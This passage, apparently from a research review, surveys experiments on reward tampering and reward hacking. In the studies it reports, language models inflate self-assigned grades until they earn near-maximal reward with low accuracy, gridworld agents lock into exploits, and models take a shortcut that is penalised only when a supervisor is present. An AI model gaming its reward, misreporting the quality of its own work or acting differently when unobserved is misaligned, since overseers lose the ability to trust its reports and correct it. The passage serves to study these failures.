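Other research suggests that the greatest risk may come earlier, while the agent's targets are still changing. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney's *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that networks trained on a sequence of different targets gradually lost the ability to update their predictions quickly. This loss did the most harm when rewards were rare. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier work that linked it to neurons becoming inactive during long training.

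In the newest evidence, from October 2026, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and in the hardest noisy settings, the main cause of failure was unstable TD learning rather than plasticity loss. An agent that had already settled into steady tampering would be past that early stage. But these agents faced changing situations and untampered rewards, as did the agents in all the other experiments on instability and plasticity described here, so nobody has yet shown that sustained tampering damages a network. A direct test would let agents control their own reward for different lengths of time, then take away that control and measure how quickly they relearned the task.

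### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their argument for tampering on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy.
- In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
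- In the self-grade condition, the model's grade, from 0 to 1, was its reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose quickly to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that tampering is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is less certain to earn a good reward.

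Separating the grades from the reward helped but didn't make all of them accurate. In the honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but about 0.55 for summaries. The incentive added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries, so more than half of it was present without any incentive. Some of this inflation may come from how accuracy was measured, since each summary was scored by how many words it shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score badly, and a model that graded it highly would appear to be inflating its grade.

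Models that tampered did not always stop doing the task. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. Once the grade determines the reward, training neither rewards nor penalises correct answers, so a model may keep a skill it already has.

The inflation levelled off because the grade couldn't exceed 1. The training method also subtracted a running average of past rewards from each new reward. If this average starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the first grade of 1 has an advantage of 0.8. After 22 grades of 1 in a row, another has an advantage of less than 0.08, while an honest grade of 0.2 has an advantage of about −0.72. As with the lever, training reinforces tampering less and less but still discourages stopping. Training lasted 500 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inflation would have lasted through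 a much longer run.

### Locking in to an exploit

According to *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on gameable environments can generalise to tampering with their own reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tracked how exploits developed within a single task. They converted well-known safety gridworlds into text so that a language model could read the grid and choose moves. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted.

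One of these worlds is the tomato-watering task, in which the agent can tamper with its observations. The researchers tested four existing models on it. GPT-5-mini, for example, got an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, a gap consistent with tampering, while another model got 5.0 for both. Because the models weren't trained further on this task, the results can't show whether the behaviour would have grown or faded with training.

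Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on two worlds with flawed rewards, using GRPO with groups of four. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no gap between the two. In the boat race, the 7-billion and 14-billion models learned to collect the same reward repeatedly instead of completing laps. Their observed reward settled at about 22 and their hidden reward near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

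The exploit may not have yielded more reward than the task. An untrained model that completed laps got an observed reward of about 24, slightly more than the trained models got from the exploit. The trained models seem to have kept using the exploit because they found it first. If all four responses in a group use it equally well, their advantages are zero, and the group contains no lap for training to reinforce.

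The second world has a shortcut that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. In the smaller models, observed reward rose sharply and then levelled off, while hidden reward stayed near zero. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third made little progress. The 14-billion-parameter model did better at the task, reaching about 40 observed and 25 hidden, but still took the shortcut. The researchers had to stop its training before it had fully converged.

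These are cases of gaming a badly specified reward, not of tampering with the reward process. The results are still relevant because the learning rule works the same way for both, but real tampering might be harder for a model to discover or repeat.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to break the pattern. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration made the model try more routes at first, but it still settled on the shortcut after finding it. A small bonus for varied choices had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. Varying individual words apparently doesn't make a model stick with a different plan long enough to learn how much reward that plan earns.
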